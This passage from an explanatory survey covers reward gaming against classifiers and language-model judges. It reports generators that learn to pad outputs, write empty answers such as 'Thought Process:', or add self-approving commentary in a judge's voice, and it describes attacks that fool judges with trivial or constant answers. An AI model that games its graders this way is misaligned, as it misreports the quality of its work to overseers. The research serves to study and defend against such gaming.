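3. Replace each of them with a copy of a rewrite from the same batch that passes, choosing the one with the highest BLEU against the original review.

Measured accuracy rises to 100%. On Yelp, self-BLEU stayed within the normal variation between training runs and reference-BLEU went up, even though a complaint about the waiter may now have a sentence about the pizza as its "rewrite". Tikhonov and colleagues saw similar behaviour with all four architectures they tested.

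The classifier may be right about every copy, so these need not be false passes. They fail because they no longer correspond to their originals, and neither accuracy nor BLEU tests this strictly enough when averaged over a batch of short, rather similar reviews. Counting duplicates would expose the trick at once. A generator that drifted towards a few stock phrases could get some of the same benefit without anyone planning it, and with enough small variations it would pass a check for exact duplicates.

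Tikhonov and colleagues also retrained each system from scratch several times. Between runs of the same architecture, accuracy differed by up to 5 percentage points and BLEU by up to 8 points. Runs with higher accuracy tended to have lower BLEU. Many published systems differed by less than that, so comparing one run of each could not establish which was better, even leaving gaming aside.

They recommended comparing rewrites with several human versions of each review. They admitted that this measure can be manipulated too, and the copying program's high reference-BLEU in the later work by Liu and colleagues supports that concern.

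### Where the cues come from

A classifier can learn a bad cue from wrong labels (noise-induced correlation), an unlucky sample (naturally occurring correlation) or a gap in its training data (covariate shift). These terms come from *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022).

They demonstrated all of them with Sudoku grids, because a program can check with certainty whether a completed grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, read row by row, and had to fill in the rest. A learned classifier supplied the reward by estimating the probability that the completed grid was valid.

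For *noise-induced correlation*, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. They deliberately mislabelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the total) as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid did. The trained classifier was right on 99.3% of the test grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried.

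A generator trained only to imitate grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. Pang and colleagues then trained a generator on the classifier's score. Its average reward rose above 0.8, and about 85% of its grids ended in 7, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training.

Test accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because only one grid in 2,000 had the flaw and a test set with the same mislabelling would count those acceptances as correct. Training included a KL penalty, but the researchers had set its weight to get the highest reward from the classifier, as an operator without access to the truth might.

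*Naturally occurring correlation* can arise without mistakes in the labels. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on expert corrections of translations from Chinese to English. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as free of errors, which is reasonable because an ellipsis leaves little room for error. A translation model trained on the scorer's output then put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score against human translations never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training. In another run the favoured token was "conduct", and the model wrote that a newspaper "has been able to conduct the military information". Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing one such token would only lead the model to others, some harder to notice.

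In *covariate shift*, the generator reaches outputs that the classifier's training data did not cover. Another Sudoku classifier learned only from grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 of those ending in another digit. Something similar happened with a summariser trained to satisfy a classifier that checks whether a summary is faithful to its articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had at most two, which is hardly enough to contradict the articles.

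Like the ellipses, "game" on Amazon reflects a correlation that was present in the data. "Great" on Yelp is closer to covariate shift, because few real reviews put the word in front of an otherwise complete, neutral sentence. The two problems need different remedies, since more balanced reviews would weaken "game" as a cue but would not teach a classifier how to label "great wendy 's has been know to be cheap".

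*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) traces how a single word can strongly influence a neural classifier, using names planted in the training texts as shortcuts. In the later layers, certain attention heads, the components that pass information between words, focused on the planted names and changed the prediction. Disabling those heads greatly reduced the shortcut's effect and changed little else, so the network had learned to process the cue fairly separately from the rest of the text.

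Pang and colleagues wanted to show that gaming can happen in text generation, and they leave open how often it does. They planted the flaws in the Sudoku data themselves. The translation and summary examples are better evidence of what happens in practice, because those cues came with existing datasets.

### Newer generators and newer judges

In these experiments, Tikhonov and colleagues used small recurrent networks, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, and Pang and colleagues deliberately chose small specialised models. Today the obvious way to rewrite a review is to ask a large language model.

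Prompting a large language model to change sentiment already worked well in 2024. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, asked GPT-3.5 to reverse the sentiment of English reviews without any examples. A classifier accepted 93.4% of the rewrites, and human raters gave a sample of 50 an average of 4.66 out of 5 for sentiment and 4.96 for content. An earlier specialised system got 84.5% from the classifier and 4.22 from people for sentiment. The higher classifier score went with a higher human rating for sentiment here, and nobody had trained GPT-3.5 against that classifier. The gaming on Yelp and Amazon came from optimising against the score, which isn't necessary when a capable generator can reverse sentiment by following an instruction.

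Language models have also begun to replace classifiers as judges. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges with human ratings of sentiment in English rewrites. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings, compared with 0.51 for a trained classifier. The correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was only 0.16, or 0.49 when it had to answer yes or no. A strong language model can therefore be a far better judge than a classifier, but not every language model is better.

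The ranking can also change with the texts. Pauli and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate how well rewrites kept the original content. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 on the sentiment examples in their own difficult test set, but at 0.36 on the older collection of system rewrites, where self-BLEU had a higher correlation.

Neither study tests whether a judge rewards an inserted "great". The rewrites in both came from systems that nobody had optimised against the judge, so a high correlation on them is no more reassuring than 99.3% accuracy on Sudoku grids was. The correlation of 0.92 was also measured with GPT-4 as the judge, an old model that many evaluators have since replaced.

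Some recent evidence suggests that spurious cues matter less for sentiment than the Amazon case implies. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that might be linked to a label, and kept those with a reliable statistical link. Another model then rewrote texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning, and they checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. For BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, 9 of the 10 patterns they tested affected its predictions, but no pattern affected predictions of film-review sentiment.

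This is a stricter test than counting words, because a word can accompany a label without the classifier relying on it. The result is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that classifiers trained on IMDb reviews had learned genre. Perhaps genre was not among the proposed patterns, or its effect was too small to register. Either way, film reviews lack the product categories that caused the problem on Amazon. The test also removes patterns from ordinary texts, whereas a generator adds them to its own. It would not flag "great", because deleting that word changes the review's meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava did find spurious correlations in RewardBench2, a preference dataset for reward models, but a correlation in the data does not show that any reward model uses it.

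The closest evidence on language-model judges under optimisation pressure concerns properties other than sentiment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias includes a preference for long or flattering answers. Gaming means that training raises the bias term. This is the equation score = property + error, with the error split into bias, which a generator can learn to increase, and noise, which it cannot.

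*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the case of keyword stuffing that comes closest to the Yelp result of six years earlier. An optimiser repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt to raise the scores that a language-model judge gave to the model's written reasons for its answers. The judge gave heavy weight to particular technical terms, and the optimiser arrived at a prompt that made the model open every explanation with a boilerplate preamble full of them. The preamble was grammatical and broke no rule. It added no meaning, but the scores went up, as they had when "great" was used in restaurant reviews.

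## Inputs built to fool a classifier

In the sentiment experiments, optimising the generators for a score incidentally exposed the classifier's mistakes. Other researchers have looked for such mistakes on purpose, mostly in image classifiers, and have worked on two separate problems.

An *adversarial example* is a natural input that the classifier labelled correctly until someone altered it slightly, changing the label but not the meaning. For example, a person still sees a lion in the altered photograph, but the classifier labels it a library. A *fooling image* is built from scratch to get the highest possible score for a label such as "motorcycle", and it need not look like anything.

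Optimising a generator is usually like searching for fooling images, because a reward for high scores does not tie a draft to any particular original. The gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a KL penalty is the textual counterpart of a fooling image. Even with the penalty, a draft does not have to stay close to one given text. Sentiment transfer is an exception because it rewrites an existing text, and the Yelp rewrites that began with a stray "great" are unintentional adversarial examples.

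Adversaries and optimisers also have different aims. John_Maxwell (2019) argues in a forum post, *The Goodhart Game*, that an adversary looks for errors, whereas an optimiser looks for high scores and may or may not find an error. He therefore thinks the popular analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law is not very deep. Still, selecting for a high score favours inputs that the classifier overrates (the regressional effect), so the inputs an optimiser selects include more of these errors than a random sample would.

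### Scores where there are no data

A classifier gives a score to every possible input, but training adjusts the scores only on and around the training data. Everywhere else, the score is whatever the fitted formula produces. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, suggest this as a possible cause of adversarial examples.

*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example with a single feature x. Half the data come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and half from a second class with mean 1, both with variance 2. The best possible classifier has log odds of x in favour of the second class. An input of 1, the mean of that class, scores only 0.73. An input of 10 scores 0.99995, although the second class produces a value that large only about once in ten billion draws.

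A search for the highest score therefore moves towards infinity, even though the classifier has made no mistake. The score shows how much more likely one class is than the other to be the source of x, but not whether either is a plausible source. Similarly, the shop's classifier gives a draft consisting of "happy" a hundred times log odds of about 120, far above any sincere reply.

### Many tiny changes

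Adversarial examples are more puzzling because they lie so close to ordinary data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes them to the way small changes add up in a linear model.

Suppose a logistic regression takes 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An image with log odds of −2.5 scores 0.08. An attacker then changes each pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.0005 to the log odds, and together they add 5. The new log odds are 2.5 and the score is 0.92, which clears a cutoff of 0.9. In general, if n features can each change by at most ε and the average size of a weight is m, the log odds can rise by up to εmn.

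Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example they would typically move the log odds by about 0.05, a hundredth as much. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail when a search picks the direction of every change.

Goodfellow and colleagues built inputs to fool a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from white to black, the error rate rose to 99%, though people could still read the digits. A neural network got 89.4% of similarly altered digits wrong. Training it on digits with random noise made little difference.

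*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the emphasis on the number of features. It argues that adversarial examples exist whenever the classification boundary lies close to the data, regardless of the number of dimensions. The worked example is consistent with this objection, because the 10,000 pixels matter only if the weights stay at 0.05. If the weights shrank to 0.0005, the same changes would add 0.05 to the log odds instead of 5.

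Text allows fewer tiny changes, because a word is either there or not. The shop's padded refusal passed because a few of its words had large weights.

### Unrecognisable images, near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for high-scoring images with an evolutionary algorithm. It kept the best image so far for each class, altered a copy of one chosen at random, and saved the altered copy as the new best for any class in which it scored higher. Some searches changed pixels one by one, while others changed a small program that drew patterns with symmetry and repetition.

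Two kinds of search, one varying pixels independently and the other producing regular patterns, were run against two frozen networks. On LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, both produced unrecognisable images that scored at least 99.99% within 50 generations. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median score across the classes was 21.6%, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

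Many of the patterns contained a feature of their target class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The search could succeed with only the features that set a class apart from the others, without assembling a whole object. Repeating a feature often raised the score a little, as a second "happy" does in the shop example.

The drawing program had already produced recognisable pictures on a website where people chose which images survived, and AlexNet often labelled those pictures sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would produce recognisable images too. The main difference was that their search selected images by score rather than by human choice.

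Some of the results were not clear false passes, because the images resemble their class once a viewer knows the label. A university art museum accepted a set of these images for a competition.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that so much searching was unnecessary, at least for small images. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits, and it gave 98.35% of them a score above 0.5 for some digit. But it often classified the noise as a 5 and never as an 8, so reaching a chosen class required some optimisation.

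AlexNet's top prediction was wrong on 42.6% of ordinary test photographs. Current classifiers are far more accurate, so the 2014 figures don't show how hard current ones are to fool. But higher accuracy on photographs does not by itself constrain the scores a classifier gives to images that don't resemble photographs.

### The Inception Score

Researchers who build image generators once relied heavily on the *Inception Score*, which had agreed well with human ratings of realism. To compute it, they run a generator's images through the Inception network, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each image, they take the KL divergence between the network's class probabilities for that image and the average probabilities over all images. They then average these divergences and take the exponential, which gives a score between 1 and 1,000. The score is high when the network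 is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

Barratt and Sharma optimised images directly against the network. Images that began as random noise reached a score of 986, and images that began as the output of an existing generator reached 900 without looking any more natural. The best scores in the literature at the time were around 10. Real photographs from the network's 1,000 classes scored about 64, so the optimised images scored about 15 times as high as real ones.

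The Inception Score has no cutoff, but it is calculated from the same kind of confidence that a cutoff tests. Barratt and Sharma point out that even developers who don't optimise the score directly select for the network's errors when they use it to choose a model or decide when to stop training. They expected this to matter only if the field kept doing it for a long time. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) still calls the score a standard metric.

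### Why robustness near the data is not enough

Tests of robustness usually measure whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a natural input changes slightly. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) states that this definition of robustness covers only points on or near the data, not the entire domain. A classifier could pass such a test perfectly and still give any score to an image unlike any of its training images.

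In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) measured both kinds of robustness in networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They also used the AUC to measure how well a network's top score separated these photographs from images in other collections.

| Test | Ordinary network | Network trained on slightly altered photographs |
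|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar photographs | 96.2% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy after slight changes chosen to cause errors | 0% | 70.4% |
| AUC, foreign images as they were | 0.942 | 0.889 |
| AUC, foreign images altered slightly to raise their scores | 0.016 | 0.574 |

The special training greatly improved the network's performance on images close to its training data. It also helped with altered unfamiliar images, but the network was still little better than chance at telling them from familiar photographs. The result understates the problem a generator poses, because the test allowed only small changes to each unfamiliar image, while a generator can write anything.

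One advantage of robust networks is that optimising against them can produce part of the property. When Augustin and colleagues made larger changes to a picture to raise a robust network's score for a class, features such as pointed ears or wheels appeared, whereas an ordinary network's score rose with only noise visible. But the robust network's score still rose before the features were distinct. Similarly, in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), a search starting from noise reached 100% confidence for every digit on two networks trained to resist small changes, but only a few of the images were almost readable.

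### Judging attacks on sentiment classifiers

A slight change to a photograph rarely alters what it shows, but one word can reverse a review. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, therefore proposed four criteria for a good adversarial text:

- It fools the classifier.
- It is similar to the original in wording and meaning.
- It reads naturally.
- It keeps the original label, so a negative review is still negative to a reader.

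Without the last criterion the task is trivial. Replacing "amazing" with "awful" changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is right.

Xu and colleagues compared six published attacks on classifiers of Yelp and film reviews. Because stronger attacks damage the text more, they tuned each attack to lower the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same levels, such as 90%, 80% and 70%, before comparing the texts. Three attacks that shifted the numerical representations of all the words and looked up the nearest real words produced incoherent text. Attacks that replaced a few chosen words did much better. In human ratings of the three best attacks, TextFooler did best overall, and at the stronger level its texts even seemed slightly more natural than the originals. But every attack lost some of the original sentiment, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing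 what the review says.

They first tried to measure fluency with a BERT classifier trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated word salad from one of the attacks as very acceptable. They switched to sentence probabilities from a language model, which agreed well with human ratings.

### A generator trained to attack

The same team's next study, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), is closer to the shop's situation. It trained a generator to rewrite Yelp reviews so that a frozen sentiment classifier got them wrong, and also rewarded the generator for staying close to the original review. "Grey-box" means that the generator needs the classifier during training but not afterwards.

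In the first version, the generator learned to push everything towards positive. The classifier still got 99.8% of the rewritten positive reviews right, but only 28.4% of the negative ones. A second version pushed reviews in both directions, but two annotators who checked a small sample found that only 12% kept the original sentiment, and they could not tell what the sentiment was in 80%.

Xu and colleagues got better results when they had the generator aim for a score of 0.6 on the wrong label instead of rewarding it for complete confidence. With this change, 46% of the sample kept its sentiment. Further changes, including word representations that separate opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" and a mechanism for copying words, raised the share to 68%. The versions differed in several ways and the samples were small, but the improvement is consistent with the earlier comparison of log-odds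 and pass/fail rewards.

They then compared the finished generator with three of the earlier attacks at similar success rates. The table gives results at the strongest level, for attacks on a recurrent network. None of these attacks had used BERT, a second classifier.

| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked classifier | BLEU with the original | Similarity in meaning (maximum 100) | Accuracy of BERT |
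|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 100 | 100 | 97.0% |
| TYC | 65.5% | 30.1 | −7.3 | 68.7% |
| HotFlip | 62.5% | 77.7 | 36.3 | 91.2% |
| TextFooler | 62.2% | 85.6 | 82.6 | 91.7% |
| Trained generator | 66.5% | 80.2 | 67.0 | 90.1% |

The four methods have similar success rates, but TYC turned "unresonable and hard to deal with!" into "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with!" Human raters judged the other three methods. They found TextFooler's texts the most natural and the closest to the originals, while the trained generator was best at keeping the sentiment.

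### Do unnatural examples count?

Much of this evidence is arguably artificial, because many successful attacks produce nonsense or change the correct label. Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues in which success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points when attacks had to better preserve meaning and grammar.

When rewriting a text really changes its correct label, the classifier is right to change its output. Counting such cases as errors makes the classifier look weaker than it is. In the shop example, it would be correct to pass a refusal that had been rewritten into a truly positive reply.

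Nonsense is useless to an attacker who needs readers to accept the text, but it can still earn reward for a generator scored only by the classifier. Word salad that passes as positive is still a false pass. How much the objection helps the shop therefore depends on what other constraints the generator is under. A KL penalty or a fluency check removes the crudest false passes, and the drop of 70 points suggests that these were a large share of the total. But these attacks mostly swapped single words, and a modern language model can rewrite a whole passage fluently, as in the 2026 case where a grammatical preamble full of technical terms raised a judge's scores.

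### Carrying over to another classifier

If an input that fools one classifier also fools others, a held-out classifier will miss it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The second photograph classifier gave 64% of the evolved images the same label as the first, but both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6%. The figures for digit classifiers were 46% and 27%. About a fifth of the images kept their label between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, compared with the one in a thousand expected by chance.

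When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute such overlap to networks learning similar weights from similar data.

Averaging several classifiers gave limited protection. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the mean score of three networks with different designs, and the mean still reached 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An averaged score is a single target, so the search can look for weaknesses that the networks share.

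In text, the attacks that made the smallest changes transferred least to other classifiers. TextFooler cut the attacked classifier's accuracy by almost 35 points but BERT's by only about 5. Xu and colleagues noticed that it changes as few words as possible and stops just past the attacked classifier's decision boundary, which is in a slightly different place from another classifier's. TYC's texts lowered both accuracies by about 30 points, perhaps because they kept so little of the original sentiment.

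A held-out classifier is therefore good at catching drafts that only just pass because of one classifier's quirks, but it is much less useful against a cue that both classifiers have learned, such as the word "game" on Amazon.

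## Language models as graders

A language model used as a *judge*, like those that rated sentiment rewrites, needs only instructions, not labelled reviews. The shop could show the judge a draft, ask whether a careful reader would call it positive, and send the draft if the answer is yes.

A language model used as a judge is still a classifier with a score and a cutoff. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the score can be the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Accepting whichever of the two words is more likely is the same as using a cutoff of 0.5. Alternatively, the judge can write out its reasoning and give a verdict several times, and the score is the share of verdicts that are "yes".

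Language-model judges are popular partly because they can recognise a right answer in an unexpected form, such as "one half" where the reference answer is 0.5. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested several graders on VerifyBench, a public set of answers that people had marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o graded 94.2% of the answers correctly, compared with 67.0% for Math-Verify, a rule-based program.

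Judges also supply the training rewards in *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). Wang and colleagues warn that these rewards reflect the judge's blind spots, which a generator can learn to exploit.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao and colleagues discovered one such blind spot when a training run went wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the generator's answer, and its YES or NO became a reward of 1 or 0. The generator's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, the trained generator wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge marked about 90% of its answers correct.

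This is stranger than a word-counting classifier passing a padded refusal, because the judge was given the correct answer. To measure how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten trivial responses to every question in five test sets. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were openers such as "Solution" in several languages. None of them answers the question, so every YES from the judge is a false pass.

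| Judge | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

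Accuracy on ordinary answers barely predicted how often a grader would accept trivial ones, such as a single colon, which look nothing like ordinary wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B and o1 differ by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted trivial answers eleven times as often as o1.

The rates also depended heavily on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space on a set of mixed-subject questions, but it accepted one 57.7% of the time on MATH, a set of high-school problems. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a judge able to solve the problem compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the answer it was supposed to grade. They occasionally saw Claude do this.

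If that is the cause, hiding the question from the judge should help. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the average rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But on one set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation. In such subjects, judges often need to see the question anyway.

Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower the average rate. The rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

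Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments NO. They combined them with 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained two judges, called Master-RM, on the result. None of the ten test answers were in the training set. Earlier researchers had trained a judge from the same Qwen2.5-7B model on only the ordinary answers, and its average rate was already 1.1%. Most of the drop from 12.6% to 0.1% therefore seems to come from ordinary training as a grader, and the fragments seem to have removed most of the rest. Master-RM-7B agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to output NO more often.

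So the known trivial answers have a fix. But ten fixed answers don't put a judge under optimisation pressure, and the problem first appeared when a generator was training against the judge. A generator trained against a Master-RM might find other answers that fool it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, still lists trivial answers among judges' weaknesses. The commercial judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates may not hold for newer ones.

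### A constant answer on the leaderboards

In an earlier study, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a similar result. They submitted a "null model", which ignores its input and always returns the same text, to three leaderboards that rank language models with a preview version of GPT-4 as the judge.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The null model won 86.5% of these comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, and 76.9% without it. The best verified real model had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, the null model got 9.55, against a previous best of 8.96. On Arena-Hard-Auto, it got 83.0%, which was within the margin of error of the best real model's 82.6%.

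Constant texts containing only a request for a high mark or self-praise won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful text was designed to confuse the judge about which parts of its input were the answers to be compared. Zheng and colleagues tuned part of it on instructions from outside the benchmarks, so it did not depend on knowing the questions. This was a deliberate attack, and anyone who read a single answer would have noticed it. The empty answers that Zhao's team found are in one respect more worrying for a developer, because ordinary training produced them without an attacker.

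### Scoring every step

A grader can also check a solution step by step. A *process reward model* reads the question and the solution up to a given step, then scores that step. How developers combine the step scores depends on what the model learned to predict. Skywork's models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, so developers use the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first mistake, so they use the lowest score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the solution gets 0.8 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second, so it clears a cutoff of 0.5 only under the first.

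*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checking each step makes it harder for bad reasoning to pass. It puts these models under increasing pressure, starting with small edits to existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length, which should barely affect the score, moved the average by at most 0.04. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted lowered the score by 0.85 for the Qwen model but only 0.45 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. Adding an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. When solutions were paired with unrelated questions, both models missed many of the mismatches, though the paper's text and its summary table disagree about which model did worse.

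They then searched for short strings of words that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string for Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the average score on eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39, and the Qwen model's scores hardly rose.

In the last test, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a generator with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the process score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."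 Because that sentence contains no mistake, a model that checks for mistakes scores it at the maximum.

The Qwen model had been the hardest to fool by adding strings to a flawed solution, because the solution's worst step still set the score. But it failed fastest in training, where the generator could learn to leave out the solution, and the low-scoring step with it.

For Skywork, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the higher reward was due to style. They rephrased the trained generator's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

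| Solutions | Average process score |
|---|---|
| Generator before training | 0.246 |
| Generator after training | 0.641 |
| The trained generator's solutions, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Accuracy on the training problems had barely changed, so the remaining 57% does not measure better reasoning. Most of it presumably came from solutions that looked more thorough but were still wrong.

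Rephrasing had hardly affected the scores in the first test, which used ordinary solutions and the larger Skywork model. Model size may therefore explain some of the difference, but one would also expect a difference if training had reinforced wordings that the grader overrates.

A generator this small may have had little chance of learning to solve AIME problems from any reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the process score can rise without better mathematics, but weaker evidence that the same would happen with a generator capable of improving.

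### Following a judge's errors through training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that could improve. To separate real progress from gaming, they used competition-style mathematics problems and measured the generator against known answers, which they kept out of the reward.

The generator was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The generator started slightly below that and soon overtook it, as might happen if a company used its previous model to supervise the next one. For each solution, the judge read the question and the visible part of the answer, without a reference answer, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.

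Kenton and colleagues then treated the judge as a classifier and tracked its *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of genuine passes, FP the number of false passes, TN the number of wrong answers that the judge rejected, and FN the number of correct answers that it rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In the earlier shop example, the MCC was 0.90 before training, when 475 of 500 positive drafts and 25 of 500 negative ones passed. After training, when 95 of 100 positive drafts and 882 of 900 negative ones passed, it was −0.06.

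In this experiment, reward hacking means a fall in the judge's MCC during training, but other things can lower MCC too. If the shop's error rates had stayed at 5% while the share of positive drafts dropped to 10%, the MCC would still have fallen from 0.90 to 0.78. A generator's remaining mistakes may also get harder to spot as it improves, as *Variation in Verification* found when it compared weak and strong models. A falling MCC is stronger evidence of gaming if accuracy also falls.

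In the three runs with the judge alone, the reward on new problems kept rising while the judge's MCC declined steadily. Accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell.

The generator had started to add commentary approving its own work, written in the voice of the judge or of an opponent mentioned in its instructions. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes described the problem as flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

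For example, one of the printed solutions answers a problem in which a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. She has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders in which she types the remaining letters. The generator assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that she types it first, which gives 128. The right answer is 704, because she may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point while she works through the others. The generator also wrote that the logic was clean and that the opponent agreed there were no flaws, and predicted an "easy win". The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

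### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to prevent this with *debate*. The same model now wrote a solution as the generator and a short attack on that solution as the critic, and the judge read the attack before voting. The generator's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever the judge voted against the solution. In another run, they based the reward on the known answers to show roughly how well the generator could do with a perfect grader.

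| Source of the reward | Judge's MCC | Accuracy on new problems | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Falls steadily | Peaks, then declines | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | Stable for much longer | Peaks later, then holds | 74.7% |
| Known answers | – | Levels off | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, or (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6). The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was truly higher, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The two-point gain is modest in any case. Debate's steadier accuracy matters more, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

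Part of the steadiness may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. The generator had therefore been optimised less by any step than in the baseline, which alone would delay gaming. Slower learning does not obviously explain the higher peak, and the generator seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training without then getting worse. But the paper compares the methods by training step, not by how far the generator had moved from its starting point.
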